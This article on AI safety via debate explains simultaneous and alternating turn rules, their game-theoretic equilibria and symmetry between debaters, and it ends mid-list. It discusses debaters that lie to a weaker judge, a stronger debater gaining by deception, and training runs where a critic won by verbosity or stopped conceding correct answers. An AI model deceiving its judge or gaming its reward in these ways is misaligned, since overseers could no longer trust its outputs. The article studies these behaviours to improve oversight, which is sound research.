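# Simultaneous and Alternating Debate: Turn Order and the Symmetry Between Debaters

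## What is a debate game, and what are its turn rules?

In a debate game, two informed players, the debaters, compete for the verdict of a less informed judge. Two lawyers before a jury play such a game, and so do two lobbyists before a legislator. In AI safety research, the debaters are usually AI systems, and the judge is a person or a weaker AI system. Economists study the same game as a form of persuasion and call the judge a listener or receiver.

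Every debate game needs a turn rule, which sets who speaks when and what each debater has seen before speaking. In alternating debate, which many papers call sequential debate, the debaters take turns and each sees everything said so far. In simultaneous debate, both debaters speak in every round without seeing the other's statement from that round.

### The debate game of 2018

Most AI research on debate starts from one short description. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with five steps:

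1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so that one side's gain is the other side's loss.

The judge follows instructions in plain language, for example that the winner is whoever said "the most useful true thing". These rules don't require either debater to defend a falsehood. Many later experiments differ from the original by assigning the correct answer to one debater and an incorrect one to the other, which makes it easy to count how often the judge is right. The debate is for training. Once the debaters have learned to play well, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer.

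Irving and colleagues designed debate to address a problem in supervising AI systems. Developers steer these systems partly by having people rate their outputs. This works even for some tasks the raters could not do themselves, since a person can see whether a robot has done a backflip, but it fails when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. Another AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may be wrong too, and so may a criticism of that criticism. A debate follows this series until it reaches a statement the judge can check. Irving and colleagues compare debate with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can watch two copies of the program play on from that move and count the score at the end. One game is a single path through an enormous tree of possible games, and it is good evidence about the tree only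 because strong players chose the path.

Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* traces the idea to Christiano's earlier attempts to break complex questions into smaller ones that a model could answer honestly. Researchers now call the general problem scalable oversight. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an AI agent that carries out a social science study. The agent might calculate hundreds of subgroup statistics and write up the most surprising one. Even an expert would find it hard to judge the finished work directly, but an opposing debater of equal skill has a reason to look for such selective reporting and tell the judge about it.

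All of this depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They leave it to experiments to settle where the claim holds, and the experiments so far support it only in part. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people, many of them from a university debating team, argue about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges reached 84% accuracy, against 74% when they heard a single expert arguing for a side chosen at random. The single expert is a weak baseline, since half the time the expert's job is to mislead. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that human judges choosing between two statements went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it. That is still not far above the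 50% expected by chance, and in most settings weaker AI judges had no comparable gain. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate on mathematics problems. A weaker AI judge stayed reliable for much longer when the model had an opponent than when it argued alone. This required a cap on the length of the criticisms, because in early runs without one the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

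### What each debater has seen

A formal definition of the simultaneous rule comes from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Write x for the question, aᵢ for the message of one debater, Alice, in round i, and bᵢ for the message of the other, Bob. A and B are the procedures by which the two produce their messages. In simultaneous debate

aᵢ = A(x, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁)

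bᵢ = B(x, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁)

so both messages of round i depend only on the question and on rounds 1 to i−1. Alternating debate leaves Alice's line as it is and adds one item to Bob's:

bᵢ = B(x, a₁, b₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, bᵢ₋₁, aᵢ)

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction in words. The distinction doesn't depend on clock time, so a round is still simultaneous if Bob writes a day after Alice without having read her statement.

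The order in which the judge reads the statements is separate from the turn rule. In the 2024 experiments, Alice's argument always appeared above Bob's in the transcript, under both turn rules. A judge with a position bias, meaning a tendency to favour what comes first or last regardless of content, can therefore give one debater an advantage even in a simultaneous debate. To offset this, Carro and colleagues, who used simultaneous turns throughout, produced a second version of every debate with the arguments in each round swapped.

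Some experiments mix the two rules. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's, and then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge chose to stop. The judge saw the speeches of a round only once both debaters had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which debater was dishonest. *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024) describes early training runs at New York University that used a simultaneous debate with one speech each. In this format, a debater can't respond to the other's speech and can only guess what it will say and answer it in advance.

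| Turn rule | What Alice has seen when she writes in round i | What Bob has seen when he writes in round i | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Rounds 1 to i−1 | Rounds 1 to i−1 | Carro and colleagues |
| Alternating | Rounds 1 to i−1 | Rounds 1 to i−1 and Alice's statement in round i | Irving and colleagues |
| Hybrid | Nothing in round 1, then as in alternating debate | Nothing in round 1, then as in alternating debate | Michael and colleagues |

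The same distinction appears in work on groups of AI agents that discuss a problem. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) calls the simultaneous format "simultaneous talk" and uses "hybrid mechanism" for a format that switches between simultaneous and sequential phases.

### One debate under both rules

Irving and colleagues explain their game with the question of where to go on vacation. Under the alternating rule, Alice opens with Alaska. Bob, having heard her, names Bali, which is warmer-sounding, and the judge would now side with him. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Each statement responds to the one before it, and the game continues until one debater sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. Alice may not switch from Alaska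 to Hawaii, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and switching concedes the point. If the judge can rank any two destinations correctly, Alice has to open with the best one, since Bob will otherwise name a better one.

In a simultaneous debate, the same two debaters write at the same time. In round 1 Alice writes Alaska and Bob writes Bali, but Bob chose without seeing Alice's answer and could have written Alaska too. In round 2 Alice raises the passport. Bob, who has not seen her objection, attacks Alaska, for example by pointing out that it is February and cold there. Only in round 3 can he bring up the expedited service, while Alice answers that the trip is planned for the summer. The judge now has six statements on two lines of argument, compared with four statements on one line in the alternating debate.

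It also matters where the debate stops. Suppose the rules end it as soon as Alice has raised the passport. In the alternating version, only Bob is left with an objection he had no chance to answer, but in the simultaneous version, both debaters are.

### Alternating debate as a special case

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras define debate only for simultaneous messages, but remark that their definition also covers alternating debate, because a debater can send an empty message. In round 1, Alice makes a statement and Bob sends an empty message. In round 2, Bob has read her statement and replies, while Alice sends an empty message. An alternating debate of n statements thus becomes a simultaneous debate of n rounds in which half the messages are empty. Any theorem that holds for all simultaneous debates therefore also holds for alternating ones.

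The rules must require the blank messages, however. If Alice can speak in a round reserved for Bob, the two are playing a different game. The construction also does not work in reverse, because blank messages cannot keep Bob from knowing Alice's statements when the rules let him see each one before he writes. The remark therefore gives one notation for both turn rules, but leaves open whether debaters would behave the same way under each.

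### The vocabulary of game theory

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Debates with a single winner fit this description, except that the rewards may add up to a constant other than zero. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, Alice received r, the share of the judge's votes that went to her, and Bob received 1−r. These rewards add up to one, but subtracting a half from each would make them add up to zero without changing either debater's incentives. The scoring in Michael and colleagues' experiment was not zero-sum. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so the two scores add up to −2 at 50/50 and about −3.5 at 90/10. Both debaters would therefore prefer an undecided judge to an even gamble between a 90/10 and a 10/90 verdict, and two players can't share such a preference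 in a zero-sum game.

A mixed strategy is a plan for choosing moves at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose one simultaneous round of the vacation debate is left. Alice can object to the passport or to the price of the flight, and Bob can answer only one of these objections. If he answers the one she raises, he wins; otherwise she does. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who foresees it, so both do best to toss a coin. The value of a zero-sum game is the result each side can guarantee itself when both play as well as possible, which here is an even chance of winning. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value if the players may randomise.

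A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The two coin tosses are an example. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of their game, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. They preferred this term to "optimal play" because they wanted to cover versions with simultaneous turns, and because a model with limited capacity may play a fully open game as though part of it were hidden.

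Two further terms describe how much a debater must know about the opponent. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when one player commits to a strategy first and the other replies as well as possible. A dominant strategy does at least as well as any other whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues use this contrast to distinguish their debate protocol from the earlier prover-estimator debate. For each dishonest strategy Alice might use, the earlier protocol guarantees that Bob has a winning strategy, but his may depend on hers in complicated ways, whereas in the newer protocol he can follow a fixed procedure.

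Suppose a majority of the published papers on some point would be enough to establish it. Alice claims that two thirds support it, but in truth no more than half do. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she counted as support, his chance of finding a misreported one is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, whichever papers she misreported. By repeating the procedure, he can bring that chance as close to certainty as he likes. Li and colleagues regard training towards a dominant strategy as much more stable in practice, which is plausible, since such a strategy stays good while the opponent is still changing.

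### Two kinds of symmetry

Role symmetry means that the rules treat both debaters alike, so that exchanging their names changes nothing. Capability symmetry means that the debaters are equally able. Irving and colleagues need the debaters to be roughly matched in strength, because if Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. With AI systems this is easy to arrange by having one network play both parts. But two copies of one network can still hold unequal positions. In an alternating debate, one of them speaks first and the other may speak last. This can create an order advantage, which is whatever a debater gains by seeing the opponent's statement before speaking or by making a last statement that the opponent cannot answer. Irving and colleagues list simultaneous moves as one of several remedies. They write that such moves make the game "manifestly symmetric",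 but warn that it may also become noisier or harder to learn.

Experiments combine role symmetry and capability symmetry in different ways. Carro and colleagues had both, with two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 writing simultaneously. A 2024 tournament by Kenton and colleagues had role symmetry without capability symmetry, since models of quite different strength gave simultaneous opening arguments against one another. In the 2026 training runs, a single model played both Alice, who solves the problem, and Bob, who criticises her solution, so the debaters matched in capability but not in role. An unrestricted Bob still beat Alice on almost every problem, which suggests that shared weights may do little to guarantee an even contest when the roles differ.

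Carro and colleagues use "capability asymmetry" to mean the gap between the debaters and the judge, which is the reason for holding a debate. The term does not describe whether the debaters are equal to each other. When experimenters assign the answers, one debater also has an advantage that researchers want to keep, because it comes from arguing for the truth. In the 2024 tournament, every debater earned a higher rating when arguing for the correct answer than for the incorrect one.

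## How does the order of moves change the equilibrium?

In the shortest possible debate, an honest debater and a liar make one statement each. If the judge's verdict depends only on the content of the two statements, not on their order, then speaking later never leaves a debater worse off. Each debater does at least as well speaking second as speaking simultaneously, and at least as well speaking simultaneously as speaking first. This result, the minimax inequality, holds in every zero-sum game in which each side moves once.

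### Proof of the minimax inequality

M(i, j) is the honest debater's chance of winning with evidence i against rebuttal j. The liar tries to minimize this chance.

1. Suppose the honest debater speaks first. Whatever evidence i the judge hears, the liar answers with the rebuttal that makes M(i, j) smallest. The honest debater therefore picks the evidence with the best worst case, and wins with chance F = maxᵢ minⱼ M(i, j).
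2. Suppose both speak at once. The honest debater can still show the evidence from step 1. The liar, who now chooses a rebuttal blind, cannot push the chance below that evidence's worst case, which is F. The value V of the simultaneous game is therefore at least F.
3. Suppose the honest debater speaks second. The liar has to commit to a rebuttal j, and the honest debater answers with the evidence that makes M(i, j) largest. The liar therefore picks the rebuttal that keeps this maximum lowest, and the honest debater wins with chance S = minⱼ maxᵢ M(i, j).
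4. In the simultaneous game, the liar could also use the rebuttal from step 3. No piece of evidence, and no random mixture of them, wins against it with a chance above S. So V is at most S.

Together these steps give F ≤ V ≤ S. All three are equal if some piece of evidence and some rebuttal are each the best answer to the other, because then neither debater would change their statement after seeing the opponent's.

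Real judges may violate the proof's assumption that the numbers in M don't depend on the order of moves. If the first statement affects how a judge reads everything after it, the inequality no longer applies. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a mathematical study of the debate game, accept that such anchoring and framing may favour the first speaker in some realistic debates.

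The debater who speaks second gains from seeing the opponent's statement, not from knowing the opponent's strategy. Suppose the liar announces the odds of each rebuttal but draws the actual one in secret. If the liar chooses the odds well, announcing them doesn't reduce the liar's chance of winning, because by von Neumann's theorem the honest debater still wins with probability at most V. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob must see Alice's statement to check the papers at random, and a turn rule can guarantee that he does. He doesn't need to know her strategy, which no turn rule can reveal.

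### Evidence and rebuttal

Suppose the honest debater can show the judge one of two pieces of evidence, and the liar can prepare one of two rebuttals. The honest debater wins with probability 0.4 if the rebuttal matches the evidence and 0.9 if it doesn't.

| Honest debater's chance of winning | Rebuttal 1 | Rebuttal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Evidence 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If the honest debater speaks first, the liar sees the evidence and gives the matching rebuttal, so the honest debater wins with probability 0.4. If the liar has to give a rebuttal first, the honest debater shows the evidence that the rebuttal doesn't match and wins with probability 0.9. When both speak at once, each does best to choose between their two options by tossing a coin. The rebuttal then matches half the time, and the honest debater wins with probability (0.4 + 0.9)/2 = 0.65. Uneven odds would leave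 a debater worse off. For example, if the honest debater showed evidence 1 in 60% of debates, the liar could always prepare rebuttal 1 and reduce the honest debater's probability of winning to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60.

With the same facts, debaters and judge, honesty has a 40%, 65% or 90% chance of winning, depending only on the turn rule.

The order of moves matters less if the honest debater has a third piece of evidence that wins with probability 0.8 against either rebuttal. If she speaks first, she shows it and wins with probability 0.8. It is also her best choice in the simultaneous game, where the value is again 0.8, because a liar who mixes the two rebuttals evenly holds each of the other pieces to 0.65. If she speaks second, she still shows whichever of the first two pieces the liar failed to rebut, and wins with probability 0.9. The effect of order therefore shrinks from 0.5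 to 0.1, and the honest debater no longer needs to randomize in the simultaneous game.

| Third piece of evidence | Honest debater speaks first | Simultaneous | Honest debater speaks second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Wins 0.5 against either rebuttal | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
| Wins 0.8 against either rebuttal | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wins 0.9 against either rebuttal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

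The order of moves matters less the closer a debater comes to having one argument that is strong against every reply. At 0.9 it doesn't matter, because the honest debater would show the same evidence with or without seeing the rebuttal.

Order also makes no difference when arguments don't interact. Kovařík and Carey consider debates in which every argument is an independent piece of evidence, as when a buyer weighs the pros and cons of a car. A judge who updates correctly can then add up the arguments' strengths, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of a claim). Suppose the judge begins undecided, one debater has arguments of strength 3, 2 and 1, the other has arguments of strength 2, 1 and 1, and each may make two. Each will use their two strongest, whatever the other does. Under every turn rule, the total is 5 − 3 = 2, which makes the judge about 88% confident in the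 first debater's claim. In the evidence-and-rebuttal example, a debater can gain by waiting because the value of a rebuttal depends on which evidence it answers.

### Debates of several rounds

For an alternating debate of any fixed length, backward induction finds the equilibrium. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) defines it as an algorithm for every finite game with perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. In one of its examples, a player proposing how to divide a sum of money offers 50–50 because they expect the other to reject 70–30. In a debate, the procedure starts from the last statement. For every transcript that could precede it, the procedure finds the statement that serves the last speaker best and records the resulting chance of winning. It then does the same for the previous statement, using those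 chances as the results of that speaker's choices, and continues back to the opening. Neither debater needs to randomise. Ties can produce several solutions, but in a zero-sum game they all have the same value.

Solving a simultaneous debate requires one more operation at each step, finding the value of a matrix game. Kovařík and Lisý (2018), in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, call games of this type "stacked matrix games". In the last round, each pair of statements leads to a verdict, so the round is a table like the one for evidence and rebuttal. In the round before, each pair leads to another such table, and the value of that table becomes the pair's entry. Repeating this step back to round 1 solves the debate, with one matrix game for every transcript the debaters could reach. The best play in any of these games may be random.

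The inequality carries over to debates of several rounds. An alternating debate in which Bob speaks second differs from a simultaneous debate only in that Bob sees Alice's latest statement before he makes his own. He can still use every strategy from the simultaneous debate by ignoring that statement, and he also has new ones. His value therefore cannot fall, provided the judge would give the same transcript the same verdict under either rule.

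The turn rule of the last round also affects how debaters open. Suppose the honest debater first chooses between two lines of argument. Line A leads to a final round with the two pieces of evidence above. Line B leads to a single argument that has a 0.6 chance of winning whatever the liar replies. If the honest debater has to speak first in the final round, line A has only a 0.4 chance of winning, so line B is better. If the final round is simultaneous, line A has a 0.65 chance and is better. An experimenter comparing the two turn rules would therefore see the debaters argue about different things from the first statement on.

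Nobody can carry out these calculations for debates in ordinary language, because there are far too many possible transcripts. AI debaters have to approach the equilibrium through practice, and Kovařík and Lisý show that simultaneous moves make this harder. They studied learning methods that eventually do as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. If both players use such a method in a single matrix game, the frequencies of their choices approach an equilibrium. In stacked games this is not guaranteed. They constructed a method that has the same property but settles far from the equilibrium when it runs separately at every decision point. Such methods do converge if they keep exploring and use average results at each decision point instead of the latest one, though learning was slower in the experiments. Two common methods converged in the experiments even without averaging. The games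 were small and abstract, but the result gives some support to the warning by Irving and colleagues that simultaneous debate may be harder to learn.

### When the last statements no longer move the judge

All three values of a one-round game lie between the smallest and the largest number in its table. If the judge will end up between 78% and 82% confident whatever the debaters say in the last round, speaking order in that round can change the value by at most four percentage points. The effect of order therefore shrinks as late statements have less influence on the judge.

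Irving and colleagues hold that debate works only if further argument would be unconvincing by the final statement. If each new statement still swings the judge to the other side, the method is failing. Researchers can check for this by asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate. However, meeting the condition limits the effect of move order only in the rounds where further argument no longer sways the judge. An opening that commits a debater to a bad answer can still decide the debate, even if the judge's opinion settles long before the end.

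Kovařík and Carey work out the consequences in a model they call feature debate. The world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number that depends on them. Both debaters know every feature. They state their answers at the same time and then take turns revealing one feature each, up to a limit. The judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but doesn't account for the debaters having chosen which ones to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins, and the margin is the difference between the two answers' distances from that belief. Debaters gain nothing by lying about a feature, because the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can test it.

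One debater wants to push the judge's belief up and the other wants to push it down. Suppose that under best play the belief ends at 0.3 if the debater pushing down speaks last, and at 0.7 if the debater pushing up does. If chance decides who speaks first, every answer from 0.3 to 0.7 is optimal, and whoever speaks last gains the full difference between the two answers. If the debaters know the order before they answer, the equilibrium changes, and the last speaker answers 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability while the first speaker gives answers that average 0.5.

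The gap of 0.4 also limits how accurate the debate can be. When the order is random, 0.3 and 0.7 are both optimal answers, so the winning answer can be wrong by at least 0.2, wherever the truth lies. Kovařík and Carey conclude, as a rule of thumb, that a debate is probably far from reliable if reversing the order considerably changes the debaters' payoffs.

In the paper's extreme example, the verdict can keep changing until the last turn. The answer is "yes" if an odd number of ten features equal 1 and "no" if the number is even. The judge thinks each feature has a 1% chance of being 1, but in fact all ten are. At first, the judge is about 91% sure that the answer is "no". Revealing one feature makes the judge about as confident of "yes", and revealing a second brings the judge back to "no". If each debater has two turns, the last speaker can choose the verdict by revealing either another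 of the ten features or something irrelevant. The judge is more than 90% sure at every point, so the judge's confidence doesn't show that the debate has converged.

Finding no order effect proves much less than finding one. Suppose a claim is true only if each of ten features equals exactly 1, and the judge considers this practically impossible for any one feature. All ten do equal 1, but the honest debater can reveal only nine, and the liar talks about irrelevant features. The judge then rejects the true claim, with the largest possible error, whoever speaks last.

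### The strategy-stealing argument

It's sometimes possible to show without calculation that the second speaker has the better position. In an experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, an image classifier that saw only the set of revealed pixels. Irving and colleagues point out that if a debater has a winning strategy when moving first, they can also use it when moving second by ignoring the opponent's latest move on each turn.

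Suppose the honest debater has a plan that always wins when they go first and each side reveals three pixels. Now suppose the liar goes first instead.

1. The liar reveals a pixel. The honest debater ignores it and reveals the first pixel of the plan.
2. The liar reveals a second pixel. The honest debater ignores this one too, and makes the move that the plan prescribes as a reply to the liar's first pixel.
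3. The liar reveals a third pixel. The honest debater makes the move that the plan prescribes after the liar's first two.

The judge now sees the same six pixels as in a debate where the honest debater moved first and the liar played the same three pixels as replies. The honest debater wins every such debate by following the plan, and so wins this one too.

The plan may, however, call for a pixel that the liar has just revealed. In that case the honest debater reveals any other pixel and proceeds as if the liar had chosen it in reply. The plan could still have produced the resulting set of pixels, and the judge cannot tell who revealed which pixel.

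The argument requires that both debaters have the same number of turns and the same items to choose from, with enough for both. The judge must ignore the order in which the items appeared and who presented them, and the debaters' claims must stay the same when the turn order changes. Under these assumptions, going second is at least as good as going first, but the argument doesn't show how large any advantage is or whether trained debaters will use it. In the experiment, the honest debater did win more often when the liar went first.

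A strategy-stealing argument gives the opposite result in the board game Hex, where John Nash used one in the 1940s to show that the second player cannot have a winning strategy. Moving first is an advantage in Hex because the game is a race, each stone belongs to one player, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. In the pixel game, nobody can win early and the pixels belong to no one, so the order of moves changes only the information each player has.

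The assumptions rarely hold for debates in ordinary language. A judge who reads a transcript will notice if a debater ignored an objection that had already been raised, and may hold this against the debater. Not answering would be excusable if the objection had come later.

### What debaters gain by under each turn rule

A debater who speaks first gains by choosing arguments that survive the best reply and by answering objections before the opponent can raise them. For example, in the row of the second table where the extra evidence wins 0.5, an honest debater who speaks first chooses that evidence, even though the other two pieces would win 0.9 against the wrong rebuttal. This incentive is good for supervising AI systems, as long as true claims tend to survive scrutiny better than false ones.

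In a simultaneous debate, being predictable lowers a debater's chance of winning, so debaters gain by hiding their plans. This can keep good evidence from the judge. If we change one number in the first table, evidence 1 wins for certain, instead of with chance 0.9, when the liar has prepared the wrong rebuttal. At equilibrium, the honest debater then uses evidence 1 less often, even though it is stronger, because the liar prepares for it more often. It appears in 5 debates out of 11 instead of half of them, and the honest debater's chance of winning rises only from 0.65 to about 0.67. The liar faces the same uncertainty and can't fit a lie to evidence that hasn't appeared yet.

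Debaters have a reason to save some claims for the last turn. Kovařík and Carey observe that debaters who are certain that the opponent can't react "can get away with making much bolder claims". The claim can even be true. In one of their examples, the answer depends on an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix for it. Both exist, but the judge at first ignores them because they are unlikely. When the liar reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and it recovers only when the honest debater reveals the fix. Earlier in the debate, the honest debater has to use a turn to do this, and a liar with many such problems can use up all the available time. A liar who reveals a single problem on the last turn wins, because the honest debater can't reveal the fix.

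*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) compared the alternating and simultaneous rules in three-round debates. Under the alternating rule, the second speaker can attack all three of the opponent's statements, while the first speaker can attack only two, so the second speaker's final statement goes unanswered. Under the simultaneous rule, each debater can attack two statements, and both final statements go unanswered. The simultaneous rule therefore gives both debaters, rather than only the second speaker, a chance to make a claim the opponent can't answer. Both then have a reason to hold something back, provided they know which round is the last. If the judge decides when to stop, as in the human debates of Michael and colleagues, a debater who waits may never get to use the claim.

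A debater who is behind also has a reason to gamble. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a losing player may start a large fight that worsens the expected score but offers some chance of winning. In a debate that ends in a simple win or loss, the gamble could be a search for a subtle argument that might prove important, or it could be a lie. Irving and colleagues suggest having the judge award a score instead, to penalize moves that worsen the expected result even when they increase the chance of an upset. Under the alternating rule, the last speaker can read everything else in the debate before deciding whether a gamble is necessary, while in a simultaneous final round both debaters have to decide without knowing what the other will say.

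## What does symmetry between the debaters guarantee?

If the rules treat two equally able debaters alike, each of them wins half the time at equilibrium. This is true of every symmetric zero-sum game, including simultaneous debate. It holds whether the judge is excellent or hopeless, so we can learn little from it about how often the verdict is right.

### Why each player gets an even chance

Let M(i, j) be Alice's chance of winning when she follows plan i and Bob follows plan j, where a plan covers everything a debater might have to say. The game is symmetric if both debaters can choose from the same plans and swapping their plans swaps their chances of winning, so that M(j, i) = 1 − M(i, j).

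1. Let v be the highest chance of winning that Alice can guarantee herself, choosing her plan at random if that helps.
2. Bob has the same plans, and the judge treats him as it would treat Alice. Whatever Alice does to guarantee v, Bob can do too.
3. The two chances of winning add up to 1. Both players can therefore guarantee v only if v is at most one half.
4. By von Neumann's theorem, the two guarantees in a finite zero-sum game add up to exactly 1 when both players may randomise. So v is one half.

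Step 4 fails if the debaters can't randomise. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to some other move, so a player who can't randomise can guarantee nothing. Playing the three moves with equal odds guarantees an even result on average, if a tie counts as half a win.

Any strategy that guarantees Alice one half also guarantees Bob one half. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which both use the same strategy, and a single network can in principle play both roles.

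The proof assumes only that the judge treats the debaters alike. A judge who tosses a coin gives each debater an even chance of winning. So does a judge who always prefers the longer statement, because both debaters then write as much as the rules allow. A judge who never makes a mistake also gives each debater an even chance, but in that case both debaters are honest.

### Drawing seats and sides by lot

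Any debate becomes symmetric if the debaters draw lots for who speaks first and who defends the true answer. Suppose the truthful side wins with probability 0.7 when it speaks first and 0.8 when it speaks second. Alice is then equally likely to get each of the four combinations of speaking order and side.

| Alice's position | Chance that Alice wins | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
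| True answer, speaks first | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| True answer, speaks second | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| False answer, speaks first | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| False answer, speaks second | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Alice and Bob each win half the time, and the verdict is right 75% of the time. The even split does not depend on the truthful side's two win rates. If those rates were only 0.1 and 0.2, each debater would still win half the time, but the verdict would be right only 15% of the time.

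The draw makes the debate fair before anyone knows its result, but afterwards the positions are as unequal as they would be without it. A debater who draws the false answer and the first turn has the same reasons to mislead as one who was assigned them by the experimenter. The draw also hides the effect of speaking order, because the ten points the truthful side gains by speaking second cancel out in each debater's total.

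Drawing lots, or running every debate both ways, helps to compare debaters. In the early training runs that samarnesen describes, each pair of models debated every question twice, switching sides the second time, because some answers are easier to defend than others. The measured differences in skill between the models were larger after this correction.

A model that debates a copy of itself wins half the time, however good or bad it is. Researchers therefore measure a model's skill by its results against other models. They measure the accuracy of the debate by how often the judge picks the right answer when the model debates itself.

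### What happens when one debater is much stronger

The theorem assumes that both players have the same plans available. A debater who can't find an argument can't use it, so a difference in ability breaks the symmetry even if the rules are identical. In rock-paper-scissors, if one player has never learned to play paper, the opponent can hold them to an average score of one third by playing rock two thirds of the time and paper one third.

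The bigger worry is that the stronger debater may stop being honest. Suppose a lie wins unless the opponent finds the flaw in it. A copy of Alice finds the flaws in 80% of her lies, so against it she wins 20% of debates if she lies and half if she is honest. Bob is much weaker and finds only 30% of the flaws, so she wins 70% against him if she lies. If she would win only 60% by being honest, she does better to lie. Drawing lots for seats doesn't help, since Alice is the stronger debater in either seat.

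The usual remedy is self-play, in which one network plays both parts and training makes winning statements more likely. The network can then use anything it learns about hiding flaws when it looks for them. Irving and colleagues add that self-play starts easy, because an untrained debater only has to beat another untrained debater, and gets harder as both improve.

They suggest going further and letting each debater read the other's activations, the numbers inside the network from which its statements come. A debater could then easily discover an intentional lie but might still struggle to refute it in front of the judge. Kenton and colleagues instead kept each debater's reasoning private in their 2026 training runs. They also mention that, with shared weights, learning one role may interfere with learning the other.

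Equal ability between the debaters does not guarantee that debate will help the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five combinations of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. The same model proposed an answer and played the critic, so the debaters were equally able in all five. Compared with hearing the proposer alone, debate made the judge better at telling right answers from wrong ones in three combinations and made no measurable difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five combinations.

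### Free and assigned answers

Irving and colleagues see two advantages in letting both debaters choose their own answers. Neither debater is given a reward for fooling the judge, a reward that would be hard to define in advance, and the training doesn't explicitly teach deception. When experimenters assign the answers, the rules can still be symmetric, but one debater has to defend a false answer.

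The two versions can give very different results with the same judge. Suppose a true answer beats a false one with probability 0.75, and each debater wins half the time when both answers are true or both are false.

| Alice's chance of winning | Bob answers truthfully | Bob answers falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers truthfully | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Alice answers falsely | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With assigned answers, the verdict is right 75% of the time. With free choice, truth is a dominant strategy, so both debaters give the true answer and the verdict is right whoever wins. If the truth beat a falsehood only 45% of the time, both debaters would lie and the verdict would never be right, although the same judge would still be right 45% of the time with assigned answers. The accuracy of the verdict under free choice therefore depends only on whether the truth beats a falsehood more than half the time.

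This is why Irving and colleagues could use assigned answers as a test. They argue that if an honest debater beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and a debater trained to play as well as possible would become honest. In their experiment with handwritten digits, with six revealed pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of debates when the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could avoid committing and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

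An average from such a test can still mislead. Two judges could each be right 75% of the time when the debaters' answers are assigned. With the first judge, the truth has a 75% chance of winning on every question, so debaters free to choose their answers would both argue for the truth, and the verdicts would always be right. With the second, the truth always wins on three quarters of the questions and always loses on the rest. Debaters who know which questions the truth loses will lie only on those, so free choice leaves the accuracy at 75%. An experimenter has to repeat debates on the same question to tell the two judges apart.

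Allowing a debater to tell the truth is also not enough if it is rewarded only for disagreeing. Kenton and colleagues told their critic, Bob, to confirm correct solutions, but rewarded him only to the extent that the judge rejected the solution given by the solver, Alice. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and a prompt that told him to attack produced the same behaviour. Alice, who could choose any answer, instead moved towards correct ones. When the researchers instructed her to give wrong answers, training gradually overrode the instruction, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as without it. This supports the hope that a debater who is free to choose an answer will find it easier to win with the truth, but Alice also recovered when she had no opponent, so debate can't fully explain the result.

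### How honest debaters could forget to expose lies

An honest equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it and stays there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle that could prevent this:

1. Both debaters learn to be honest, and on the way they learn to point out flaws.
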